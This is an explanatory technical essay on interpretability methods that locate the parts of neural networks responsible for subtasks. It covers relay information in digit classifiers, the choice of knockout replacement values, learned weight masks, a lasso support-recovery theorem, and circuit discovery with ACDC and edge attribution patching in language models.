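The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with 28 × 28 pixels. Both networks have 784 input nodes (one per pixel), 20 hidden nodes, and ten output nodes. The output node with the highest activation is the network's answer. Recognising each digit is a separate subproblem.

The first network learned all ten digits together through backpropagation and reached 96 percent accuracy after 43 passes through the training images. For the second network, the control, Hintze and Adami trained ten small networks, each with two hidden nodes and one output, to tell one digit from the other nine, then combined them without further training. The output for 7 receives signals only from the two hidden nodes that learned to recognise 7, because every other weight into that output is 0. A good method should therefore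 find the two nodes trained for each digit.

### Relay information

Information theory measures uncertainty, or entropy, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and ten equally common digits have $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. The information that the network's answer contains about the digit in the image is

$$I(X_{\text{in}};X_{\text{out}})=H(X_{\text{in}})+H(X_{\text{out}})-H(X_{\text{in}},X_{\text{out}})$$

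where $H$ is entropy, $X_{\text{in}}$ is the true digit, $X_{\text{out}}$ is the answer, and the last term is the entropy of the two taken as a pair. If the network is always right, the pair is no more uncertain than the digit alone, so the information is 3.32 bits. If the network guesses at random, the pair has 6.64 bits of entropy and the information is 0.

All of this information has to pass through the hidden nodes. Divide them into a candidate set $Y_R$ and the remaining nodes $Y_0$. The relay information of the candidate set is

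$$I_R = I(X_{\text{in}};X_{\text{out}};Y_R \mid Y_0)$$

The part before the bar is the information that the digit, the answer and the candidate nodes all share. The bar means "given the states of the nodes in $Y_0$", so the formula leaves out anything those nodes already reveal. It can also be written as a difference:

$$I_R = I(X_{\text{in}};X_{\text{out}}\mid Y_0) - I(X_{\text{in}};X_{\text{out}}\mid Y_0,Y_R)$$

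The second term is 0, because the hidden nodes together determine the answer. Relay information is therefore the information that the digit and the answer still share when only the states in $Y_0$ are known. To get the relay information about 7 alone, Hintze and Adami replace the digit with "is it a 7?" and the answer with the output for 7. One image in ten is a 7, so this relay information can be at most about 0.47 bits.

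Suppose a network passes on a single random bit through two hidden nodes, and put A in the candidate set and B in $Y_0$:

| How the nodes carry the bit | Relay information of A | Information in A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A copies the bit, B is constant | 1 | 1 |
| A and B both copy the bit | 0 | 1 |
| B is random, A is 1 if the bit differs from B | 1 | 0 |

The second row conflicts with Hintze and Adami's claim that removing one duplicate leaves the information unchanged. The claim holds for the information in the last column, which is also the kind their proof about the search uses. But the relay information, as they define it, drops from 1 bit to 0 as soon as one duplicate moves into $Y_0$. Their pseudocode doesn't exactly match either kind of information, so their results on redundant nodes call for some caution.

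The entropies were calculated after sorting each hidden node's activations into two clusters, "low" and "high". Twenty such nodes have about a million possible joint states, far more than 60,000 images can cover. The observed states varied much less, with an entropy of about 3.32 bits, equal to that of ten equally common patterns. The sorting discards differences within each cluster that may affect the output.

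### Shrinking the set one node at a time

The search for the nodes that matter is greedy, which means that it makes the best single move at each step and never goes back:

1. Start with all 20 hidden nodes in the candidate set.
2. Try removing each node in turn and calculate the relay information of the nodes that stay.
3. Permanently remove the node whose loss costs the least.
4. Repeat until no nodes are left.

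The greedy search takes 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 tests, whereas an exhaustive search must test all $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, nonempty sets. On a desktop computer, the greedy search took about 30 seconds for all ten digits and the exhaustive search took about 24 hours.

Hintze and Adami ran both the greedy search and the exhaustive one. For any given digit, fewer than 0.9 percent of all sets had more information than the greedy choice. They conclude that the greedy search is almost always correct, but 0.9 percent of a million sets is still about 9,000. The percentage also doesn't show how much information is lost by choosing the greedy set, which would be more useful to know than its rank.

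The method relies on the fact that a set of nodes can't contain more information than a larger set that includes it. Hintze and Adami prove that removing a group of nodes loses at least as much information as removing the node in it whose removal loses the least. They acknowledge that duplicate information can still mislead the search. If three nodes carry the same information as another two, all five look equally dispensable, and the first node removed determines which group remains. The search could follow every tied option, but this would take much more computation. They did not try it because they don't expect such duplicate sets to be prominent in many networks.

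The proof doesn't rule out mistakes in networks without duplicates either. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 carry 1 bit together but nothing separately, as in the last row of the table, while node 3 carries a different 0.9 bits alone. If the search compares the information in the nodes that stay, it removes node 3 first, because that loses 0.9 bits, while removing node 1 or 2 would lose 1 bit. It then removes node 1 or 2, and the remaining node carries nothing, although keeping node 3 would have preserved 0.9 bits.

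Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, found that such pairs are common in small evolved networks. Their networks had to repeat a sequence of bits after various delays. In one network that did this perfectly, two memory nodes together predicted an output with certainty, but neither alone predicted it at all. The networks had only eight memory nodes, so Bohm and colleagues could examine all 255 sets of nodes and didn't need a greedy search.

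### How well the method recovered the known parts

In the composite network, the method correctly gave the two nodes trained on each digit high values for both of Hintze and Adami's scores, importance and essentiality. A node's importance is the information lost, summed over every removal up to and including its own. Its essentiality is the information lost by removing that node alone.

Similar digits caused some confusion. Hintze and Adami warn that nodes trained to recognise 1 may also react to 7 because the two look alike. Such a node contains information about 7 even though it has no connection to the output for 7. In their results, node 16 appeared to be important for the digit 1, but its essentiality for that digit was zero.

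*Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2019) tested another information measure, transfer entropy, on evolved networks with known wiring, and the same mistake was common. Transfer entropy measures how much one node's state improves a prediction of another node's next state when the prediction already uses the second node's past. In networks that located sounds, it correctly detected an average of 21.5 influences between nodes but also reported 34.4 that did not exist.

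Similar digits can also share nodes that the network uses to classify them. *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (2024) reports deleting 80 nodes, 40 percent of a hidden layer, from a digit classifier. Accuracy fell sharply on groups of images containing 4s and 9s and hardly changed on almost all the other groups. A knockout like this can show that the network uses the same nodes for both digits, which can't be established from a correlation between node and digit.

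In the network that had learned all ten digits together, Hintze and Adami found no clear modules. Information about each digit was spread over many nodes, which they call smearing. Many nodes with high importance had low essentiality. They attribute the low essentiality to redundancy, although by the formula as written, it would mean that a node provides little information by itself. In a follow-up, *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Sardar, Khan and colleagues trained 100 such networks at each level of dropout, which randomly switches off nodes during training. Dropout increased smearing over a wide range of levels.

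Hintze and Adami also checked the sets with knockouts, silencing sets of hidden nodes and measuring the loss of accuracy on each digit. Larger sets tend to carry more information and do more damage when silenced, so the analysis also accounted for set size. Relay information explained at least 75 percent of the variation in damage in the composite network and at least 45 percent in the ordinary one. It predicted damage much better than set size did. The reported statistical significance is extremely strong but means little, because the sets overlap heavily and all come from the same 20 nodes.

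The composite network is a good test of whether a method can separate ten functions, but it contains no deliberate backups. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses a harder control with 24 parts: three critical parts, three redundant pairs, three pairs whose members work together, two parts that each have a standby duplicate, three weak parts, and two that do nothing. Passing this test would show that a method can tell a backup from an idle part.

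### How this differs from ARK

ARK searches for a set of connections that reproduces a node's activation, while relay information measures the information a set of nodes carries about the digit and the answer. A node that reacts to 1s and 7s can therefore make the information measure misleading, but ARK would start at the output for 7 and never reach a node with no connection to that output. ARK's first step would be easy in the composite network, because it could drop the 18 zero-weight connections into each output without causing any error.

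The next step would be impossible because each hidden node in the ordinary network receives 784 connections, which have about $10^{236}$ subsets. Relay information avoids this problem because it doesn't require examining the connections from the pixels, but it also can't show which pixels matter.

Greedy search is justified here because adding a node to a set never reduces the information in it. A greedy search could also make ARK faster, but it would lack this justification because adding a connection with its original weight can increase ARK's error. ARK measures the size of each error, so it can detect changes that disappear when activations are sorted into "low" and "high".

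### The value that replaces a silenced node

Unlike relay information, the effect of a knockout depends on the replacement value. *Shannon observables* (2025) explains how the two are related. If a lesion holds a neuron constant, later layers can have at most the information that the other neurons carry, whatever the constant. The actual damage can still depend on the constant, because the later weights are adapted to the neuron's normal activations.

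Hintze and Adami silenced nodes by setting them to 0. They chose 0 because a node that is always at 1 would seem useless if a knockout also held it at 1, while holding it at −1 could do great damage. Setting a node to 0 has the same effect as deleting it along with its weights, but it isn't always neutral. If both hidden nodes for 7 are at 0 in the composite network, the output for 7 stays at a fixed value that depends on its bias. If that value were higher than every other output, the network would classify every image as a 7, and its accuracy on 7s would be perfect.

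Knocking out a node in a Markov Brain also requires choosing a value to replace its output. Markov Brains are small evolved networks of logic gates that read from a shared set of nodes and write back to it. Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017) explain in *Markov Brains* that a node can't just be removed, because the gates that read it would have connections to nowhere. The experimenter can set it to 0, 1 or a random value, and the loss of function depends on that choice.

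*Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) used this difference. The animats, simulated agents with 12 binary nodes, had to pass through doors in a series of walls. A signal inside each door indicated where the next one was, but the animats lost the signal when they left the door, so they had to remember it. For each node, the researchers fixed at 0 or 1 either the value that gates read from it or the value that gates wrote to it.

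| Knockouts that lower fitness | What the node does |
|---|---|
| reading 0 and reading 1 | stores or processes information |
| only one of the two | supplies a constant |
| writing, but not reading | controls a motor, and no gate reads it |
| reading, but not writing | receives a signal from a sensor |

For example, suppose a gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, and one input is always 1. Fixing that input at 1 changes nothing, but fixing it at 0 keeps the output at 0. A memory node has to take both values, so fixing it at either one does damage. In the fittest animat, only one of the four internal nodes affected fitness when knocked out, even though the other three were connected.

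The test can misclassify a backup as a constant. In the "A or B" circuit with two duplicates, fixing A at 1 does damage but fixing it at 0 does not, so A looks like a constant 0 even though it carries the full signal. Checking whether A's activation ever varies, as Velez and Clune did for their bias nodes, would correct the error.

Nodes with continuous activations have many more possible replacement values. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them all on one scale. For two contrasting inputs $x$ and $x'$, let $m$ be the midpoint of a node's two activations and $\Delta$ the activation on $x'$ minus the one on $x$. Replacing the activation on $x$ with $v$ gives a "dose" of

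$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint, and −1 replaces it with the activation on the other input. Suppose a hidden node has an activation of 0.9 on an image of a 7 and 0.5 on an image of a 1. The midpoint is 0.7 and $\Delta$ is −0.4, so setting the node to 0 is a dose of −3.5, far beyond the −1 that would give the node its activation on the 1. If the node's average over all digits is 0.6, replacing its activation with that average is a dose of only −0.5.

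Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models by changing the main neurons behind a true-or-false judgement. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 made a contribution to the answer that depended reliably on the dose and changed almost linearly between −1 and 1. Two researchers who silence the same neuron with different values can therefore measure different amounts of compensation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that interventions often push activations outside their natural range, where they can trigger pathways that are normally inactive.

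The choice of replacement values seems to matter most when researchers keep a small part of a network and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the kept parts of a language model preserved 33 percent of its predictions when researchers set the rest to 0, but 3 percent when they replaced the rest with activations from other inputs. Zeros preserved more predictions partly because they also removed components that worked against the right answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that a comparison between circuits also depended on the replacement values. Circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs used to find them when the replacements came from other inputs, but this advantage was not significant with averages and vanished with zeros.

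Other results depend less on the choice of replacement. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared silencing neurons associated with a task's own domain with silencing neurons from other domains. Silencing the task's own neurons hurt accuracy more in every domain, whether the replacement was zero, an average or an activation from a contrasting input. This is good evidence that the replacement did not cause the separation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead fits the constant that does the least damage, so that a poor choice of constant can't exaggerate a component's importance.

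ARK's knockouts leave a signal's term out of the sum, which is equivalent to replacing the signal with 0. For a node that switches between −1 and 1, 0 is the midpoint. Replacing signals with their averages would let ARK delete the connections out of bias nodes too, if the experimenter added the lost constants to the biases of the next nodes.

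## Learned weight masks in networks trained by gradient descent

ARK would have too many sets of connections to test in networks as large as the digit classifiers. A learned mask replaces that search with training. The experimenter freezes the trained weights, gives every connection an on-off gate, and trains only the gates, using examples of one subproblem. A penalty on the subnetwork's size pushes the gates to close, and the connections whose gates stay open form the subnetwork for that subproblem. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) used such masks to test whether ordinary networks divide their work into parts.

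### How the gates learn

During training the gates are random. Gate $b_i$ is 1 (on) with probability $\sigma(l_i)=1/(1+e^{-l_i})$ and 0 (off) otherwise. The logit $l_i$ is the number that training adjusts, and it starts at a value that gives a probability of 0.9. The objective is

$$\min_{l}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x;\,w\odot b),\,y\big)\Big]+\alpha\sum_i l_i$$

Here $w\odot b$ is each weight multiplied by its gate, $f$ is the output of the gated network for input $x$, and $L$ measures how far that output is from the correct answer $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples and random gates. The last term pushes every logit down equally hard, so a connection survives only if closing its gate would raise $L$ enough to offset that push.

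Gradient descent has to know how the loss changes when a logit moves slightly, and a gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful slope. Csordás and colleagues therefore compute a soft version of each gate from two random numbers between 0 and 1:

$$s_i=\sigma\Big(l_i-\log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\Big)$$

The gate is on if $s_i$ is above 0.5. The network runs with this hard gate, but training uses the slope of $s_i$ in place of the hard gate's slope. For example, a probability of 0.9 means a logit of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If $U_1$ is 0.05 and $U_2$ is 0.9, then $s_i$ is 0.24 and the gate is off. The slope is 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.18, so training can still raise the logit if the connection would have helped. At this logit, $s_i>0.5$ is equivalent to $U_1>U_2^9$, which happens with probability 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, as intended.

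After training, a gate stays on if its probability is above 0.5. Most probabilities end up close to 0 or 1, so this last step changes little.

The hard gates matter because a gate of 0.3 would scale a weight instead of keeping or removing it, and the resulting network could compute a different function. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) allows such values during training. It stretches the soft gate with $\min(1,\max(0,1.2s-0.1))$, which is exactly 0 when $s$ is below 1/12 and 1 when it is above 11/12, and it penalises the probability that a gate isn't 0. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies this method to transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and rounds the gates to 0 or 1 at the end.

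*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023) is a software tool for finding such subnetworks in widely used vision and language models. It also includes a version that gradually hardens soft gates instead of using random ones, and a simple baseline that deletes the smallest weights.

The penalty strength, $\alpha$, has the same role as ARK's error threshold. Csordás and colleagues set it by training a mask on the whole task. They raise $\alpha$ until performance drops, then lower it slightly until the masked network keeps, for example, 95 percent of the original performance.

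A mask needs only one trainable number per connection, so Csordás and colleagues could use masks on a network with more than 12 million connections, training each mask for 20,000 steps. Learning a mask also avoids two of ARK's problems. The loss comes from the output of the whole masked network, so it includes errors that build up or cancel between layers. The subproblem needs examples but not its own output. However, gradient descent may miss the smallest set of connections.

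### Two operations, and one operation twice

In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers from 0 to 99. A signal indicated which operation to use, and only the last two digits of the answer counted. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The researchers trained a feedforward network, in which signals only run from input to output, and an LSTM, which processes its input over several steps and has a memory. They then trained one mask for each operation and tested both the mask and its inverse, which keeps everything the mask removes. The table shows accuracy in percent.

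| Connections kept | Feedforward, adding | Feedforward, multiplying | LSTM, adding | LSTM, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| addition mask | 100 | 0 | 100 | 3 |
| all but the addition mask | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| multiplication mask | 1 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| all but the multiplication mask | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

Each mask is sufficient for its own operation and useless for the other. For example, the feedforward network with the addition mask adds even when the signal is set to multiply. However, the removal results don't support treating the masks as two separate modules. Removing either mask from the LSTM destroys both operations, and only one of the four removals leaves the other operation mostly working.

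The amount of overlap is harder to interpret. One measure is the number of shared connections divided by the number in at least one of the masks. The multiplication mask had 3.8 times as many connections as the addition mask, so this measure couldn't exceed 1/3.8, or 26 percent, even if every connection in the addition mask was also in the multiplication mask. Dividing by the size of the smaller mask would give 100 percent in that case. Csordás and colleagues therefore mostly relied on accuracy after removing connections. They found more sharing in the input and output layers than in the layers between them.

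A second experiment tested whether the networks would reuse one adder to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, which had separate inputs and outputs. The networks learned a separate adder for each sum. Without the weights in the mask for the first sum, the LSTM had 2 percent accuracy on that sum and 100 percent on the other. For the feedforward network, the accuracies were 20 and 94 percent.

The masks could also show little sharing because they are bad at detecting it. To check, Csordás and colleagues copied one sum's input and output weights to the other, so that both sums reached the hidden layers in the same form. The two masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers, which is good evidence that the original separation was real. The researchers conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the functions are alike.

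They found little reuse in a digit task either. Each new version of the task shuffled the pixels differently, so a network could have relearned only its first layer and kept the rest. Fewer than 20 percent of the connections were shared until the network ran out of free ones.

In the experiment with two sums, the feedforward network's 20 percent accuracy after the removal suggests a partial second solution, since guessing gives 1 percent. When Csordás and colleagues removed only the mask's hidden connections and left the input and output layers complete, accuracy stayed around 90 percent on both sums. When they instead limited those outer layers to the connections that a mask for the full task had kept, the feedforward network fell to 7 percent on the first sum. Some of the connections that a mask discards as unnecessary are evidently enough to keep a second solution working. They suggest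 that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the job, but they could not fully explain the result.

When masks were trained on nine of an image classifier's ten classes, accuracy on the tenth fell by 40 to 60 percent in a small network and by almost 100 percent in a much deeper one, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. With airplanes left out, the classifier mistook them for birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. This suggests that each class depended on some connections of its own, in addition to features it shared with similar classes.

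### Subnetworks that the network never used

Training a mask can also find a subnetwork that computes something the intact network doesn't. In the six-node parity circuit of Hadad and colleagues, the output always equals $x_2$, but keeping only node 2, which copies $x_1$, makes the output equal $x_1$. A mask trained to report $x_1$ would therefore score 100 percent, although the intact circuit matches $x_1$ only half the time. Testing the inverted mask, which removes only node 2, would reveal the mistake, because the output would still match $x_1$ half the time but would no longer reliably match $x_2$.

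The problem can be much worse in a large network, which has so many subnetworks that some may perform a task by chance. *Parameter-Efficient Masking Networks* (2022) describes how researchers found masks that give a randomly initialised network reasonable performance without training its weights. The mask must have created the function in such a network, since the weights had not learned one that it could discover.

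Csordás and colleagues reply that their networks were already trained and that each subproblem was part of the original task, so a mask should succeed most easily by selecting the connections that already solve the subproblem. They also tested this by masking only the early layers or only the late ones. A newly created computation would probably not fit with the unmasked layers, but accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward network on the two sums, where accuracy fell further when the early layers were masked. A smaller version behaved normally, so the likely cause is that the mask cut some of the large network's backup routes in half.

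This is reassuring about the masks as a whole, but the penalty on mask size can still favour a shortcut. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves, then trained masks on examples in which "jump" never appeared with other words. The intact networks had learned the combinations, but the masked networks did much worse on them. The researchers take this as evidence that the networks had learned separate patterns instead of a reusable rule. They may be right, but the size penalty would also remove a general rule if fewer connections could handle "jump" by itself.

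Comparing trained networks with random ones is a more direct control. Béna and Goodman did this in 2021 and found that masks performed substantially better in trained networks. They had a similar problem when they retrained a network's output layer to see what information its hidden nodes contained. The new output layer did very well even when the hidden nodes had random weights, so they forced the signal through a bottleneck of five nodes.

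Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used random networks to check each of their results. Their trained networks had to pick the odd one out of four images, three of which followed a rule such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". The masks were for "inside" alone and "touching" alone, which the networks had never had to judge separately. The risk that a mask creates a function instead of finding one is therefore greater than in the arithmetic experiments. If the network has a part for "inside", that part should do better on "inside" than on "touching", and the network without it should do better on "touching" than on "inside".

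Most results for the image and language networks had this pattern, though some were mixed. In an image network trained on number and contact, contact appeared to have a small subnetwork of its own, while number was more spread out. But three sets of results, including the one for number, did not differ significantly from those in randomly initialised networks. The others did, so masks can provide evidence of separate parts, but a high score on the subproblem isn't enough without this comparison.

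Another useful check is to repeat the mask training and compare the results. Csordás and colleagues trained pairs of masks on the same image subproblems, and the two masks in a pair shared an average of 93 percent of the connections that either contained. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) found that three masks for the same knowledge in the language model GPT-2 small had only about 3.7 percent of their connections in common. Requiring three masks to agree is stricter than requiring two, and these masks had a different purpose, to find connections whose removal deletes particular facts. Even so, such low overlap makes it hard to call any one of the three masks the place where the network stores those facts.

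### How sparse the wiring has to be

If wiring predicted function, much of this training would be unnecessary. Béna and Goodman tested whether it does by setting the wiring of a network with two groups of 100 nodes. Each group received a handwritten digit, and the network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other group only a single bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

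There are 10,000 possible connections from one group to the other. If a fraction $p$ of them exist in each direction, then

$$Q=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

On two of the three measures, specialization started to rise only when $p$ was below 0.01, which means fewer than 100 connections each way and a $Q$ above 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5. The third measure used masks that kept 5 percent of the weights and counted how many of those were in each group. It began to rise at a higher $p$, but rose substantially only when $p$ was below about 0.11. Networks with a $Q$ of 0.35, which most researchers would consider modular, had about 1,760 connections each way and little or no specialization.

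The exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. Béna and Goodman point out that their task requires very little communication, which could explain why the groups specialized only when they had almost no connections between them. In their later experiments, smaller groups specialized more, and correlated digits prevented specialization, since one digit already revealed much about the other. When both groups received both digits, they specialized only if each group was too small to recognise both digits. With many connections between the groups, specialization dropped as soon as they started to communicate, so a group's score can depend on when the experimenter measures it.

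*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise warns that separating modules in the architecture doesn't guarantee them meaningful roles. Instead, it makes groups of nodes compete for inputs during training, which led the groups to respond to different classes of input.

### The 2026 support-recovery theorem

A penalty on connections can encourage specialization without anyone defining the groups in advance. Clune and colleagues showed this in evolved networks. *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) studies it in networks trained by gradient descent, and proves the conditions under which such a penalty can identify exactly which inputs each task needs.

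The theorem is about a linear model. Each task $r$ has responses $Y_r=X\beta_r+\varepsilon_r$, where $X$ contains the predictors, $\beta_r$ the true coefficients and $\varepsilon_r$ the noise. The predictors with nonzero coefficients are the task's support, $S_r$. With $n$ records and all the tasks side by side in $Y$ and $B$, the fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\lVert Y-XB\rVert_F^2+\lambda\sum_{j,r}|B_{jr}|^{\gamma},\qquad 0<\gamma\le 1$$

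With $\gamma=1$ this is the lasso, the penalised alternative to best-subset regression. Under the theorem's conditions, given below, the lasso has a global minimum whose nonzero coefficients are exactly those in $S_r$, with the correct signs. For $\gamma$ below 1, there is a strict local minimum with the same property, but a lower minimum may exist elsewhere, and training may never reach the right one.

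The conditions for the lasso, leaving out the index $r$, are:

- The support is small, the predictors have the same scale, and the relevant ones are not close to being combinations of each other.
- The noise has a correlation of at most $\tau$ with any predictor.
- The smallest true coefficient, $b_{\min}$, is large enough to survive the penalty: $M(\tau+\lambda)<b_{\min}/2$, where $M$ is 1 if the relevant predictors are uncorrelated and can be larger otherwise.
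- The irrelevant predictors can't imitate the relevant ones. If $C$ contains the correlations between predictors and $S^c$ is everything outside the support, then $\lVert C_{S^cS}C_{SS}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)\rVert_\infty\le 1-\eta$ for some positive $\eta$.
- The penalty is strong enough to suppress the noise: $(1+\lVert C_{S^cS}C_{SS}^{-1}\rVert_\infty)\,\tau\le\eta\lambda$.

For $\gamma$ below 1, a different requirement replaces the last two conditions. Near the true coefficients, the squared error must curve upwards more strongly than the penalty curves downwards.

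Suppose, for example, that two uncorrelated predictors matter, both with a coefficient of 1, and an irrelevant third has a correlation of 0.4 with each. The left side of the fourth condition is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the condition holds with $\eta=0.2$. If the noise level $\tau$ is 0.02, the other conditions require a $\lambda$ of at least 0.18 and below 0.48. At $\tau=0.05$, no $\lambda$ satisfies them. If the correlations are 0.6, the left side of the fourth condition is 1.2, and the condition fails at any noise level.

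Exact duplicates always violate the conditions. An irrelevant copy of a relevant predictor makes the left side of the fourth condition equal 1 when that predictor is the only relevant one, and two copies within the support violate the first condition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the backup pairs that cause trouble for ARK.

### The multitask experiments

Shi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 nodes to compute five functions of two seven-bit numbers: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. Each function had its own outputs. They found the masks by knockout rather than by training gates, setting each of the 194,700 weights to zero by itself and measuring the squared change in each function's output. The mask for a function keeps the quarter of the weights in each layer with the largest effects on that function, leaving out any whose effect is practically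 zero.

Subnetworks for one function kept much of their accuracy on it and did worse on the others. The same happened with logical functions, pictures of digits and a small transformer. A moderate lasso penalty made the subnetworks much smaller with little loss of accuracy on their own function. Penalizing squared weights, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero, left the subnetworks larger and less specialized.

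Shi and colleagues measured specialization with a score that is 0 if the important weights matter equally to all five functions and 1 if each matters to only one. Without a penalty, the median score for the last of the three blocks of hidden weights was 0.28. With a penalty of strength 5, it rose to 0.88 during training, while the first block stayed much less specialized. Unlike ARK, this method could also have found separate parts near the inputs, so the result is good evidence that the early layers were shared.

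The accuracy figures call for some caution because they count individual bits and are relative to the full network's accuracy. In one experiment, the weakest full network got 78 percent of the bits of $a(a+b)$ right, so a subnetwork that got half the bits right by guessing would have a relative accuracy of 64 percent. Shi and colleagues also used the same held-out examples to select weights and to test the result. Single knockouts give both members of a backup pair a low score, so a mask could omit both, whereas ARK would keep one.

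In a more demanding test, they connected the extracted subnetworks to each other. One arrangement fed the output of the addition subnetwork, together with $a$, into the multiplication subnetwork to get $a(a+b)$. The other computed $a^2$ and $ab$ separately and then added them. At the two strongest penalties tested, both arrangements matched or beat the full network on this function without further training. The subnetworks can therefore work on each other's outputs. But the experimenters supplied the connections between them, so the test doesn't show that the intact network computes $a(a+b)$ in either way.

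### From the linear theorem to a real network

Shi and colleagues connect the theorem to the masks by assuming that a trained network is close to linear in the effects of its individual weights. Suppose that in the exact linear model every relevant weight has a knockout score of at least $\kappa$ and every irrelevant weight has a score of 0, and that the measured scores are off by at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is less than $\kappa/2$, any cutoff between $\delta$ and $\kappa-\delta$ separates the two groups.

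They state that nothing guarantees this in a nonlinear network. Keeping the top quarter of the weights doesn't ensure that the cutoff falls in the gap, or that a gap exists. For $\gamma$ below 1, the proof also relies on a penalty that becomes infinitely steep at zero, but the penalty in the experiments includes a small constant that keeps the slope finite.

The approximation is most doubtful when many weights are removed together. A weight's score estimates the effect of removing it while the rest of the network is intact, but the extracted subnetwork has lost most of its weights and may have very different activations. Even with the correct support, a subnetwork can give wrong answers if the remaining error is large enough to push an output bit across its threshold. A subnetwork may also perform another's function even if their supports overlap little. Shi and colleagues therefore treat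 sufficiency and specificity as questions for experiments on the actual masks.

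## Circuits in language models: the same search at large scale

Researchers search language models for circuits, which are small subnetworks that can produce one behaviour by themselves. These circuits usually consist of parts larger than single weights.

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Its main components are attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks, which are small feedforward networks that process each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that all later components take as input, so each component is connected to the later ones. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers often use as a test case, has about 32,000 such connections. Each carries a long list of numbers instead of one activation.

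### ACDC, one connection at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced a search called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which works back from the output as ARK does. A common example is the name task. After "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave an apple to", the model should predict "Mary". For each prompt, the researcher also writes a corrupted prompt that lacks the pattern under study, for example one with other names. The search then goes like this:

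1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the signal on every connection.
2. Start at the output node and take one of its incoming connections.
3. Replace that connection's signal with the stored one, run the model on the original prompt, and compare its prediction with the intact model's.
4. If the replacement makes the prediction worse by less than a threshold $\tau$, keep the replacement for good. Otherwise restore the connection.
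5. Repeat for the node's other incoming connections, then for every earlier node.

The comparison in step 3 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where $P(t)$ is the probability that the intact model gives token $t$ and $Q(t)$ is the probability after the replacements. If the intact model gives Mary 90 percent and John 10 percent, and the reduced model gives them 80 and 20, the divergence is about 0.037. With a threshold of 0.004, ACDC would keep a connection whose loss caused that much change. The threshold limits the increase at each step, not the total. A thousand removals that each add 0.001 would all pass, and the final divergence would be 1.

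| | ARK | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | output to input | output to input |
| What it tests | every set of a node's incoming connections | one connection at a time |
| What it compares | the node's own activation | the model's final output |
| What replaces a removed signal | 0 | the signal from another prompt |
| Tests for a node with $p$ connections | $2^p$ | $p$ |

ACDC avoids some of ARK's mistakes by testing the final output. Its error includes the effects of earlier removals on the rest of the model, and it ignores changes in a node that never affect the prediction. But it has to run the model for every candidate connection, which *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes as taking substantially more computation than gradient-based methods.

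Testing connections one at a time makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If two connections are exact backups for each other, ACDC drops the one it tests first and keeps the other. The order also affects whether it keeps a connection that only cancels the harm done by another, like the one in the *Space Invaders* network. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of order by shuffling the heads within each layer of GPT-2. The circuits for the name task had 353 connections on average. Only 174 connections appeared in every circuit, and 608 appeared in at least one.

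ACDC did well on a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. It kept 68 of the 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand, and these covered all five types of component in the known circuit. It did less well on the name task, where, unless the threshold was very small, it missed the heads that work against the right answer. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, it did poorly when it replaced the signals on removed connections with corrupted ones, and perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

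Gradient methods estimate each connection's effect instead of measuring it in a separate run. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in each connection's signal by the slope of the model's score. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all connections together. The estimate can be poor where the slope changes quickly, so the variant EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two prompts.

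### Scoring a circuit

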